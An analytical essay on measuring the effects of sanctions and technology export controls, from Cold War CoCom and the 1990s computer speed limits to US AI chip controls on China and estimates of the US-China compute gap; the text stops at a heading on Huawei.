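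Researchers also struggle to tell a real effect from chance. They usually repeat the calculation for each comparison country, as if it had been sanctioned, and check whether the real target has the largest gap. With ten comparison countries, the target would have the largest gap by chance one time in eleven, so even that result is weak evidence. A year after the Iran article, Gharehgozli tested the method on simulated data in a dissertation, *Synthetic Control and Dynamic Panel Estimation* (2018). The errors were so large that the estimated effects, though sizeable, were not statistically different from zero. The 17 per cent is therefore a reasonable central estimate with a wide and uncertain margin of error.

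### Choices by senders and by researchers

Sanctions tend to fall on countries that are at war, badly governed or in crisis, and such countries often have weak economies anyway. Anyone who simply compared them with other countries would mistake some of that weakness for an effect of sanctions. Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that the supposed cause depends partly on the outcome, or on something else that affects the outcome. Felbermayr and colleagues note in their 2024 review that scholars have long known of the problem but that much of the literature has ignored it.

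Some studies deal with the missing comparison by matching each sanctioned country with a similar one that was not sanctioned. Others look for an instrument, meaning something that makes sanctions more likely but affects the economy only through them. One study used a target's geographical and genetic distance and its voting patterns as instruments. These choices are easy to question, since distance also affects trade directly.

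The timing of a measure can also depend on the outcome. If officials tighten a rule whenever they discover evasion, the strictest rules will coincide with the most evasion, and a careless analyst might conclude that strict rules cause evasion.

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a large or statistically significant effect than one that finds nothing. A standard check is to compare small, imprecise studies with large, precise ones. If the small ones report bigger effects, other small studies that found little or no effect have probably gone unpublished.

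The evidence of publication bias in sanctions research is mostly indirect. Felbermayr and colleagues report that estimates of the effects of sanctions change a good deal with the statistical model, which gives researchers room to choose a striking result. Nooruddin put the explanations favoured by earlier studies into one model of 71 American cases, and only cooperation with the sender was statistically significant. The sample may have been too small to detect the others, but selective publication could also explain why most of the earlier findings disappeared. It could also explain the split that van Bergeijk found between early and later studies of trade links. Journals do publish some negative results, including Morgan and Kobayashi's.

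### The same problems with compute

Chip controls, like the Cold War technology embargo that Drezner mentions in EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), come with no demand. Researchers therefore shouldn't credit chip controls with successful threats, as they might credit sanctions. But controls have other unseen effects, because companies change their plans when they expect a rule to stop them.

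Licence approval rates can make export controls look weaker than they are. Suppose that buyers in the target country want 100,000 advanced chips. Sellers expect officials to refuse most exports, so they apply to ship only 10,000, and officials approve 9,000. The 90 per cent approval rate makes the rule look ineffective, although 91,000 of the chips that buyers wanted were not exported. To measure that shortfall, an evaluator needs an estimate of what buyers would have ordered, but the companies best placed to provide one have an interest in the answer. A chipmaker that wants looser rules, for example, may exaggerate its lost sales. The buyers may also have found other chips, so 91,000 unsold chips do not mean that the target country lost that much compute.

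A manufacturer can also redesign a chip to fit within the limit. If the new version runs at 60 per cent of the original's speed, buyers who take 100,000 of them instead of 100,000 originals lose 40 per cent of the computing power. If they buy 150,000, they lose only 10 per cent. Export records would show no violations in either case, so counting violations cannot distinguish a rule that worked well from one that had little effect.

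The most likely unseen effect of compute thresholds is anticipatory compliance, in which a company starts to follow a rule before it applies. In a hypothetical group of ten AI developers, two test their models for dangerous abilities before anyone proposes a law, eight do so by the day before it takes effect, and nine do so a year later. The law appears to have added one developer if the comparison starts on the day it takes effect, but seven if the comparison starts before the proposal. Some of the six that began in between may have been responding to customers or to a scare in the news. Internal documents showing when and why each company began testing would be better evidence than either comparison.

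Endogeneity probably biases estimates for chip controls in the opposite direction from most sanctions. No government would bother to deny advanced chips to a country without a promising AI industry, so the target is likely to be growing fast already, and comparing it with slower countries would hide some of the damage. Selective reporting particularly affects the evidence on smuggling, since journalists who look for smuggling and find none usually have no story to publish.

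Synthetic control compares a target with a weighted average of other countries. It offers little help here because the chip controls have one main target, China, which is too large to match. If China has 100 units of compute and the largest available comparison country has 40, no weighted average can exceed 40. The United States is big enough, but it imposed the controls, and its companies may buy the chips that China cannot. A researcher could match growth rates instead of amounts, but compute in a small country building its first large data centres may grow quickly for reasons unrelated to China.

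Comparing companies within China is more promising. A researcher could follow companies that depended on the restricted chips and similar ones that did not, and see whether their spending or models diverged after the rule. This would show how much more the dependent companies suffered, but not any harm that fell on both groups equally. It would also mislead if the dependent companies rented compute from the others, since that would spread the loss and shrink the difference between the groups.

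## Cold War technology controls and the computer limits of the 1990s

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the embargo on advanced technology that Western governments maintained against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It aimed mainly to deny the bloc such technology, including computers and chips. In the 1990s the United States also began to limit computer exports by speed, and officials had to keep raising the threshold.

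### The committee in Paris

Governments coordinated the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It had no treaty, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement among the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Their officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technology, which included computers, software, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. Members could block one another's sales, a power that members of CoCom's looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lack.

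A CoCom member that wanted to sell a listed item could request an exception by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use. During the East-West thaw of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. One let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, and the sale probably improved Soviet missile guidance. Lind and Mastanduno, drawing on Mastanduno's 1992 history, *Economic Containment*, judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its lists were narrow, and that its discipline weakened afterwards.

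The American list then grew. In 1976 a Pentagon task force argued that controls should protect the know-how to design and manufacture a product more than the product itself. It even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, because using them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. By the 1980s the Pentagon was insisting on controls for personal computers that, as the *Economist* noted at the time, anybody could buy in a thousand different places.

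*Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies report, concluded that the United States had been right to tighten its controls since the late 1970s but was now in danger of overcorrecting. The panel worried that lost sales would leave American companies with less to invest in new technology, including technology the military needed. Any measure of a lead therefore has to include how much the controls slow the leader. If they slow the target by two years and the leader by one, the lead grows by only one year.

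### How far behind the Soviets were

The best-known estimate is in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years in 1985. Taking the middle of each range, Soviet chipmaking was at the Western level of 1964 in 1975 and at the Western level of 1980 in 1985, so it covered 16 years of Western progress in 10 years.

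In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, thought that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. By another estimate, the lead was still four to six years in 1985, after shrinking for a decade. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless they covered different technologies. Mountain's figure is for the whole lead, and he did not say how much of it the controls had caused.

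The lead over the Soviets shrank during and after the years when CoCom members were granting thousands of exceptions. This is what one would expect if the controls had been holding the Soviets back, so a before-and-after comparison that treats the shrinking lead as a failure for CoCom could be misleading. A better test is whether the Soviet lag grew relative to its earlier trend. CoCom can't be tested this way for chips, because the embargo began about a decade before anyone built an integrated circuit, and so there was never a Soviet chip industry free of controls to serve as a baseline.

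Comparing technologies within the Soviet Union helps a little. The Pentagon judged the Soviets roughly equal to the West, or slightly ahead, in the explosives, materials and sensors used in tanks and artillery. According to the CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development*, Soviet weaknesses were most evident in microelectronics, computers and automation. Western governments were hardly more willing to share advanced weapons technology than computers, so denial alone is unlikely to explain why the Soviets lagged so much further in computers than in weapons technology.

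### Why the lag is hard to attribute

The Soviet Union got a great deal of what CoCom tried to deny it. In about ten years it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some legally and many through front companies and false paperwork. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credited this equipment with most of the progress Soviet chipmakers had made. It also reported that the Soviets closely copied Western designs. The Ryad computer reproduced the architecture of the IBM 370, and a copy of Intel's 8080A processor kept the American part number. The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, so it had a reason to emphasise how much technology the Soviets were getting.

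The same document contains some evidence that the controls worked. Soviet military industries issued more than 3,500 requests a year for particular Western machines and documents, and Soviet records showed that collectors met about a third of them. The Pentagon took this as a strong sign that export controls, counterintelligence and company security had an effect, but the evidence is weaker than that. Some requests may have failed because the collectors were overstretched, and the Soviets kept pursuing the unmet ones, so a failure in one year may have been only a delay.

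Copying chips helped the Soviets catch up but also kept them behind, because they could copy a chip only after someone else had made it. Lind and Mastanduno cite the historian Chris Miller, who argues that in such a fast-moving industry the strategy "condemned them to backwardness". The Pentagon expected copying to become harder as chips grew to hundreds of thousands of connections, because an engineer would have to trace each one.

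Central planning was probably the main cause of the technology gap between the Soviet Union and the West. Even the Pentagon blamed Soviet dependence on Western technology chiefly on poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread the technology it obtained was perhaps the most important cause of the gap.

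It may be impossible to divide the lag among these causes. Suppose the Soviets would have been two years behind with neither central planning nor controls, four with planning alone, three with controls alone, and eight with both, because planners were especially bad at coping with shortages. Removing the controls would then cut the lag by four years, and removing central planning would cut it by five. Those cuts add up to nine years, although the two causes together added only six. An evaluator can still estimate what the lag would have been without the controls. In this example it would have been four years instead of eight, so the controls doubled the lag.

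Central planning would have produced poor technology even without CoCom, so people who don't ask what would have happened without the controls tend to give them too much credit. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, see CoCom's impact in the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology after the collapse, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology in detail, concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. His judgement would support raising the embargo's contribution mark in the Hufbauer catalogue from 2 to 3, which is enough to classify it as a success.

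### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Averages can hide the most important leaks, such as one that began in 1981, when a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB arranged to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, each machine was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a ship's propeller nine metres across, cutting along nine axes at once. The four cost $17.4 million. The export papers described them as a simpler model that CoCom allowed. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls.

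The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad to make smoother and therefore quieter propellers for submarines, which NATO detected by sound. Tech Monitor reports an estimate that new sensors to detect the quieter submarines would cost $1 billion, or about 57 times the price of the machines. The sale would barely have affected an audit that measured CoCom by the share of banned goods it stopped.

It is not clear how much harm Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviets did. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported in 1988 that American officials had contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba Machine had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were supplying similar equipment. Norwegian police later found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviets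 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. If the Soviets already had good enough machines, the Toshiba sale made less difference than the sales that had gone unnoticed.

How much one leak matters depends on what leaks. A milling machine can make propellers for years, so a single machine may be enough for a fleet. An AI chip adds only its own computing power, and a developer who needs 50,000 chips gains little from ten smuggled ones, so the total quantity that gets through is usually the right thing to measure for chips. A chipmaking machine is more like the milling machine because it can keep producing chips. A stolen copy of a trained model is also like the milling machine, because its new owner can duplicate it at will.

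### When containment makes sense

CoCom also depended on whether the Soviets could buy elsewhere. In *Economic containment as a strategy of Great Power competition*, Kim (2019) defines economic containment as using economic policy to weaken a rival's material capacity for military aggression, which makes it a kind of denial. He argues that it is viable only when the leading power can impose larger losses on its rival than it suffers itself, and that this depends largely on whether the rival has other trading partners.

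Suppose an embargo costs the sender 20 in lost sales. A target with nowhere else to buy loses 50, which is 30 more than the sender loses. If the target can replace most of the goods from a third country, it may lose only 10, which is less than the sender loses. The third country's companies may also pick up the sender's lost sales and can spend the money on catching up.

*Compound Containment* (Kim 2022) finds that the United States added broad economic restrictions to its military containment of the Soviet Union in 1947–50 and again in the last year of the Carter administration, but largely did not under Reagan. CoCom's narrower controls on technology continued throughout. Kim's theory is about when a government will choose containment, and he does not measure how often containment works.

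The theory suggests checking, for any chip control, how quickly the target can find a substitute and how good the substitute is. By Kim's standard, controls on computer exports to China cost the United States little. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that China bought $780 million of American computers and components in 2004, about 3 per cent of such exports, although it might have bought more without the controls. But substitutes were widely available, because a buyer who could not get a supercomputer could link ordinary machines together.

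### A limit that kept moving

The United States set its computer limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A company needed a licence to export a machine rated above the limit for its destination. In 1992 the limit was 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it rose to 1,500. From 1996 each group of countries had its own limit. China and Russia belonged to a group that the government thought might divert computers to weapons work, and until August 2000 military buyers in that group faced lower limits than civilian buyers.

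| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia (MTOPS) | Months until the next increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 42 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 7 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | – |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Officials had little choice but to raise it if they wanted it to apply only to unusual machines. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, fast enough to have needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

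Anyone can estimate how long such a limit will stay above ordinary machines:

lifetime = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ speed of an ordinary machine)

If ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months, they reach a limit set at eight times their speed after three doublings, or four and a half years. In August 2000 the government chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because it expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000, to be widely available early the next year. At that rate of doubling, ordinary machines would reach the limit about two months after those computers appeared. The government raised it in January 2001.

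Enforcement fell behind too. The law required officials to inspect many of the exported computers at their destinations, and in January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

### The audit of 2000

In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the whole system ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) based this conclusion mainly on clusters, groups of many ordinary computers that work together on one problem. Engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". One Indian computing centre on the American list of suspected weapons developers was openly advertising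 its own cluster design.

The auditors also found that MTOPS was a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly data moved between the processor and memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

GAO showed that a determined buyer could get around the limit, but the limit may still have had some effect. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build, and that without a manufacturer's software users had to do much of the work by hand. Weapons laboratories also seem to have thought that ready-made machines were worth some trouble to get. After the United States refused several sales, Russia evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where Soviet scientists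 had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiations.

Clustering is a more serious problem for AI than it was for the supercomputers of 2000, because AI developers already have the software to link thousands of chips. A limit on the speed of each chip therefore does not limit total computing power. Lewis, in *H200*, draws the same lesson from MTOPS, and doubts that export controls in general weaken a rival enough to give the United States an advantage. A limit on individual chips can still raise costs, since a developer using weaker chips needs more of them, more electricity, and more equipment to connect them.

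GAO also complained that nobody had worked out what the limit was protecting. The law required the president to report on every military use of computers up to the new limit. A study for the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had identified 172 such uses, but the president's report covered only 22. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, which the August increase had just freed from licensing for civilian buyers. The study's researchers said they could not tell which countries were able to use the machines in these ways, because the government had not collected the information. The limit rose to 85,000 MTOPS a few months later, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the government had again failed to assess the effect on national security.

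A limit that is raised to keep up with the market gradually stops matching the dangers that justified it. A weapons simulation that needed a 20,000-MTOPS computer in 1996 needed about the same in 2002, when China could buy a machine nine times as fast without a licence. A fixed limit would not have helped for long, because ordinary computers and clusters would soon have passed it. The AI thresholds now in law face a similar problem, and better algorithms make it worse.

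## US chip controls since 2022: how large the compute gap is and how much of it they caused

The United States now controls exports of AI chips based on their speed, as it did with computers in the 1990s. Most of the debate is about chips from Nvidia, an American company. By the end of 2026, the leading American AI developers had roughly ten times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. The controls caused part of that gap, but American companies also spend several times as much on AI, so they would probably be well ahead even if Nvidia could sell any chip to any customer.

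### What makes a chip controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security scores each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). (IFP is the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.) In simplified form it is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

If a chip can work with numbers of several sizes, its highest score counts. Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

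Under the limits in force since October 2023, a chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800, or if its TPP reaches 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) reaches 5.92. Without the second test, a manufacturer could sell the same silicon as several small chips, each scoring just under 4,800.

Nvidia designed its H20 to stay under these limits. The H20 scores 296 × 8 = 2,368, and because the chip is large, its density is only about 2.9. But Nvidia kept its memory bandwidth high, so data moves in and out of its memory quickly. Processing speed matters most for training a model, while memory bandwidth often matters more for running a trained one. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the H20 runs models better than the H100, which the United States bans from China.

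### Four years of changes

The October 2022 rule covered chips at least as fast as Nvidia's A100 both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed only the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes these exports as matching American performance despite the rule. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange condition and added the density test, which ended sales of both chips.

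By then Nvidia had sold 790,000 of them, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. IFP estimates that Nvidia went on to produce about 1.46 million H20s in 2024 and 2025. TPP allows a rough comparison in H100s, since an H100 has the same score as an H200 and an A800 scores about 5,000:

790,000 A800s × 5,000 ÷ 15,800 = 250,000 H100s

1,460,000 H20s × 2,368 ÷ 15,800 = 219,000 H100s

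The first figure is too low because some of the 790,000 chips were the faster H800s. China therefore got more processing power from one year under a badly drafted rule than from all the H20s that followed. Many of those older chips are presumably still working, so part of the compute China has today was bought under a rule that the Bureau replaced three years ago.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim was to concentrate the largest training runs in the United States and countries it trusted. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

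The administration had meanwhile tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that opposed the decision. That summer the administration said it would grant the licences after all. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes this as an attempt to return to how things stood before October 2022.

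In late 2025 President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned half-size version of its newest Blackwell design. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, from the previous generation. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming it would deny H200 licences and began reviewing them case by case (IST, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The rule caps sales of each chip to China at half the number already sold for use in the United States, and the government takes a 25 per cent fee. CNAS (2026), another think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 per cent of them to American customers, so China could buy up to 850,000.

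### How large the gap is

Pilz and Khan, in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, compare the two countries at the end of 2026 in several ways.

| What they compare | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Compute of the five largest developers on each side | 10 to 1 |
| Compute by where the chips are | 11 to 1 |
| Compute by the home country of whoever uses it | 8.1 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth instead of processing speed | 6.2 to 1 |

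For the top five developers, there is an estimated 80 per cent chance that the true ratio lies between 6 and 18. All the other ratios fall inside that range, so the uncertainty in counting chips is at least as large as the differences between the measures.

The second and third rows differ because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. For example, if the United States has 110 units of compute and China has 10, the ratio by location is 11 to 1. If Chinese companies rent 3 of the American units, the ratio by user is 107 to 13, or 8.2 to 1. The rented units are less than 3 per cent of the American total, but they increase the compute available to Chinese companies by 30 per cent. The ratio by location is better for judging whether the controls keep chips out of China, and the ratio by user is better for judging what Chinese developers can build.

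The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller because the chips available in China lag less in bandwidth than in processing power. By IFP's specifications, Nvidia's B300 has about 4.4 times the TPP of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, but only 2.5 times the memory bandwidth. China is therefore closer to the United States in its capacity to serve users than to train new models.

The top-five ratio leaves out chips scattered among smaller companies. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute for one laboratory to match its American competitors. A country with a tenth of America's compute could do that for a while if its government were willing to deprive other users of compute.

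Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, allow an independent check. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites Epoch data in which the main American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. That is about eight times China's total, though the two figures may not stop at the same date.

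Smuggling alone makes that figure uncertain. Epoch's numbers imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production, and its 90 per cent range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's total could therefore be from 1.5 to 2.8 million, which would put the ratio between about 11 to 1 and 6 to 1.

Two other recent estimates are close to these. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses 9 to 1, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, uses about 7 to 1. CSIS's ratio for the end of 2025 is much lower, at 3 to 1, because it compares 14.3 million American chips with 4.6 million Chinese ones without adjusting for quality. This method counts an H20 the same as an H200, which has more than six times the processing speed.

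The much higher ratios in some policy papers usually describe new chips, not all the chips in use. IFP projected that the United States would get 31 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China if there were no Nvidia exports and no smuggling. Its later paper on the H200 gave a range of 21 to 49 times. The ratio depends on whether American developers make full use of four-bit arithmetic, which triples the speed of a B300 but isn't supported by the H200 or Huawei's chips.

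Most people who publish these ratios also have a position on the controls. Pilz and Khan want a longer American lead, as their title shows, and Khan co-wrote the IFP paper that opposed selling the B30A. It is unclear which way any bias would run, because someone who favours controls can cite a large gap to show that they work or a small one to show that they need tightening. The risk of bias is greater when the same people explain what caused the gap. IFP, for instance, says the controls "have succeeded" and cites a fivefold American advantage, without subtracting the advantage American companies would have had anyway.

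### Spending and controls

A country's share of the world's compute depends on how much its companies spend and how much compute each dollar buys. For two countries:

compute gap = spending ratio × cost penalty

Suppose American companies spend $50 billion on chips, Chinese companies spend $10 billion, and the controls make Chinese companies pay twice as much for the same computing power. American companies then spend five times as much and get twice as much computing power per dollar, so the compute gap is 10 to 1. Without the controls, and with the same spending, the gap would be 5 to 1.

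It is tempting to say that the controls caused half the gap, but equal spending would have removed four-fifths of it. As with the Soviet lag, the shares add up to more than the whole. When causes multiply, logarithms give shares that add up properly:

share due to controls = log 2 ÷ log 10 = 30%

share due to spending = log 5 ÷ log 10 = 70%

This still leaves out any spending that the controls suppressed. If Chinese companies spent $10 billion but would have spent $15 billion had they found more chips worth buying, the gap without controls would have been 50 to 15, or 3.3 to 1. The controls would then have tripled the gap, and their share would be 48 per cent.

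*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a rough estimate that compute costs around 60 per cent more in China than it would without the controls. IFP's figures for Huawei chips suggest a similar cost penalty. IFP calculates that an H200 delivers 70 per cent as much processing per dollar as a B300, and about 16 per cent more than a Huawei 910C. The 910C therefore delivers about 60 per cent as much per dollar as a B300, so its buyers pay about 1.7 times as much for the same processing.

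Individual cases vary widely around this average. At the prices IFP uses, an H20 costs more than three times as much as a B300 per unit of processing, although the H20 is a reasonable buy for running models. Chinese companies that rent Nvidia's best chips abroad may pay no penalty.

The spending gap is easier to document. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. Those totals include buildings and other expenses besides chips. For AI chips alone, the AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones in 2025. If the controls make compute 1.6 times as expensive for Chinese companies, as the project estimates, the compute gap is 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 to 1. Without the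 controls, it would be 4 to 1.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks this treats an effect of the controls as an independent cause. He reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expects that to rise to nine times by 2027.

McGuire's main explanation is that Chinese companies cannot get enough chips to fill more data centres. On this view, the controls limit how many chips these companies can buy as well as raising prices, so some of the money they would spend on chips goes unspent.

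There is some evidence for rationing. Asia Society reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had to cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of their earlier number because its servers could not meet demand. A company with paying customers waiting would normally buy more servers. But Zhipu is a start-up, and it may have lacked money as well as chips. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories to both the controls and limited capital. American developers also earn far more revenue, as Wang points out, so they can justify spending that their Chinese rivals could not.

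Comparing spending before and after October 2022 would not show how much of the gap the controls caused, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule and the American spending boom followed. The spending gap would widen if the controls held Chinese companies back, but also if American companies had better access to money when the boom began.

### What China would have bought

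Another approach is to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought if Nvidia had been free to sell them. IFP did this for the B30A in 2026. It assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000, and that American users would get three-quarters of the American chips not meant for China. The table shows four of its nine scenarios, all of which assume that manufacturers can produce extra chips for China without taking them from anyone else.

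| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China (B300-equivalents) | US advantage in new compute |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31 to 1 |
| No exports, smuggling continues | 276,000 | 11.7 to 1 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0 to 1 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 million | 2.4 to 1 |

The most realistic comparison is between the second and third rows. They imply that a ban with leaks nearly triples the American advantage, from 4.0 to 11.7. If manufacturers could not produce extra chips, sales to China would also leave fewer for Americans, and the advantage with exports would fall from 4.0 to 3.3.

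Most of this depends on the 26 per cent figure, China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Nvidia was far smaller then and earned much of its revenue from graphics cards for video games, so that figure is a weak guide to China's share of a market in which four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in a year. At the price IFP expected for the B30A, $22,500, the third scenario would have cost Chinese buyers about $51 billion in 2026, nearly as much as Alibaba plans to spend in three years. Several large companies together could perhaps have paid this, but IFP gives no direct evidence that they would have. The 45 per cent scenario assumes heavy stockpiling, perhaps with government subsidies.

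For the H200, IFP lowered its estimate of Chinese demand because the chip is worse value than the B30A. It assumed that Chinese companies would spend the same amount but get 70 per cent as much compute, with up to $15 billion in subsidies. Unrestricted sales would then reduce the American advantage in new compute to between 6.7 to 1 and about 1.2 to 1.

McGuire assumed sales of three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He calculated that the 2026 sales alone would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. He defends the figure by noting that three million H200s would be only about 9 per cent of the compute Nvidia produces, while China used to provide 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue. But even at $20,000 each, three million would cost $60 billion, and TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put unconstrained Chinese demand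 at only $40–50 billion. The January rule then allowed less than a third of McGuire's number. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that sales at that cap would still raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026.

The AI Futures Project's cost penalty implies that the controls multiply the gap by about 1.6, and IFP's scenarios imply about 2.9. These figures suggest that without the controls, the 10 to 1 ratio between the top developers would have been between 3.4 to 1 and 6.3 to 1. The calculation is crude because IFP's figure covers only one year's new chips, while the 10 to 1 ratio also includes older ones. The 1.6 estimate probably understates the effect because it leaves out spending that the controls suppressed, while the 2.9 estimate relies on a generous guess about Chinese demand. On either estimate, the controls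 made the gap substantially larger, but American companies would still have had several times as much compute as Chinese ones without them.

### Why the reversals are poor experiments

When a government lifts a chip control, any jump in sales should show how many sales the control had been preventing. The United States lifted controls on the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, and sales stayed low both times. Other factors kept sales down, so the low sales don't show that the controls had little effect.

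The most important was the Chinese government, which by October 2025 had banned purchases of the H20. IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived, and McGuire thought the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. In December IFP noted that China had not restricted the H200 and expected companies to buy it in large numbers, but Chinese customs soon held H200s at the border. Morales, a journalist at the website Tom's Hardware, reported that demand was still high and that some companies were considering buying on the black market.

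In July 2026 more Chinese buyers had American licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Beijing admitted the first H200s in August, case by case. Each company's American licence allowed it up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The chips kept outside would count towards China's compute if it is measured by who uses the chips, but not if it is measured by where they are.

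Sales rose in the quarter that ended on 25 October, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number CNAS thought the rule allowed. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), its interim chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

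Supply was also short. The H200 needs the same kind of advanced memory as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and TechInsights warned in December 2025 that Chinese orders would compete directly with existing customers' orders. Low sales to China could therefore mean Nvidia had more profitable uses for the memory.

Stockpiling also distorts the comparison. RAND says slow rule updates let Chinese companies buy ahead of each new restriction. Suppose a company needs 100 chips a year, buys 150 in the year before a ban and none in the year after. Its purchases fall by 150, but over the two years it is only 50 chips short. If the government then lifts the ban, a company with a stockpile may order little at first, even if it will need many more later.

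Buyers also had to consider whether the licences would last. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, found that many participants feared relying on a supply that Washington could cut off again. A company may not want to build a data centre around chips it might be unable to replace, so its orders under a temporary licence are weak evidence of what it would buy in a permanently open market.

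Chinese companies paid $2.4 billion in one quarter for H200 chips that they could not legally have bought a year earlier, so the old rule had been blocking at least some purchases they wanted to make. The net gain in compute was smaller if the H200s replaced chips that the companies would otherwise have smuggled or bought from Huawei. For most of 2026, however, Beijing's own restrictions also helped keep H200s out of China, so the US controls caused only part of that year's shortfall.

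## Huawei and the claim that controls backfire

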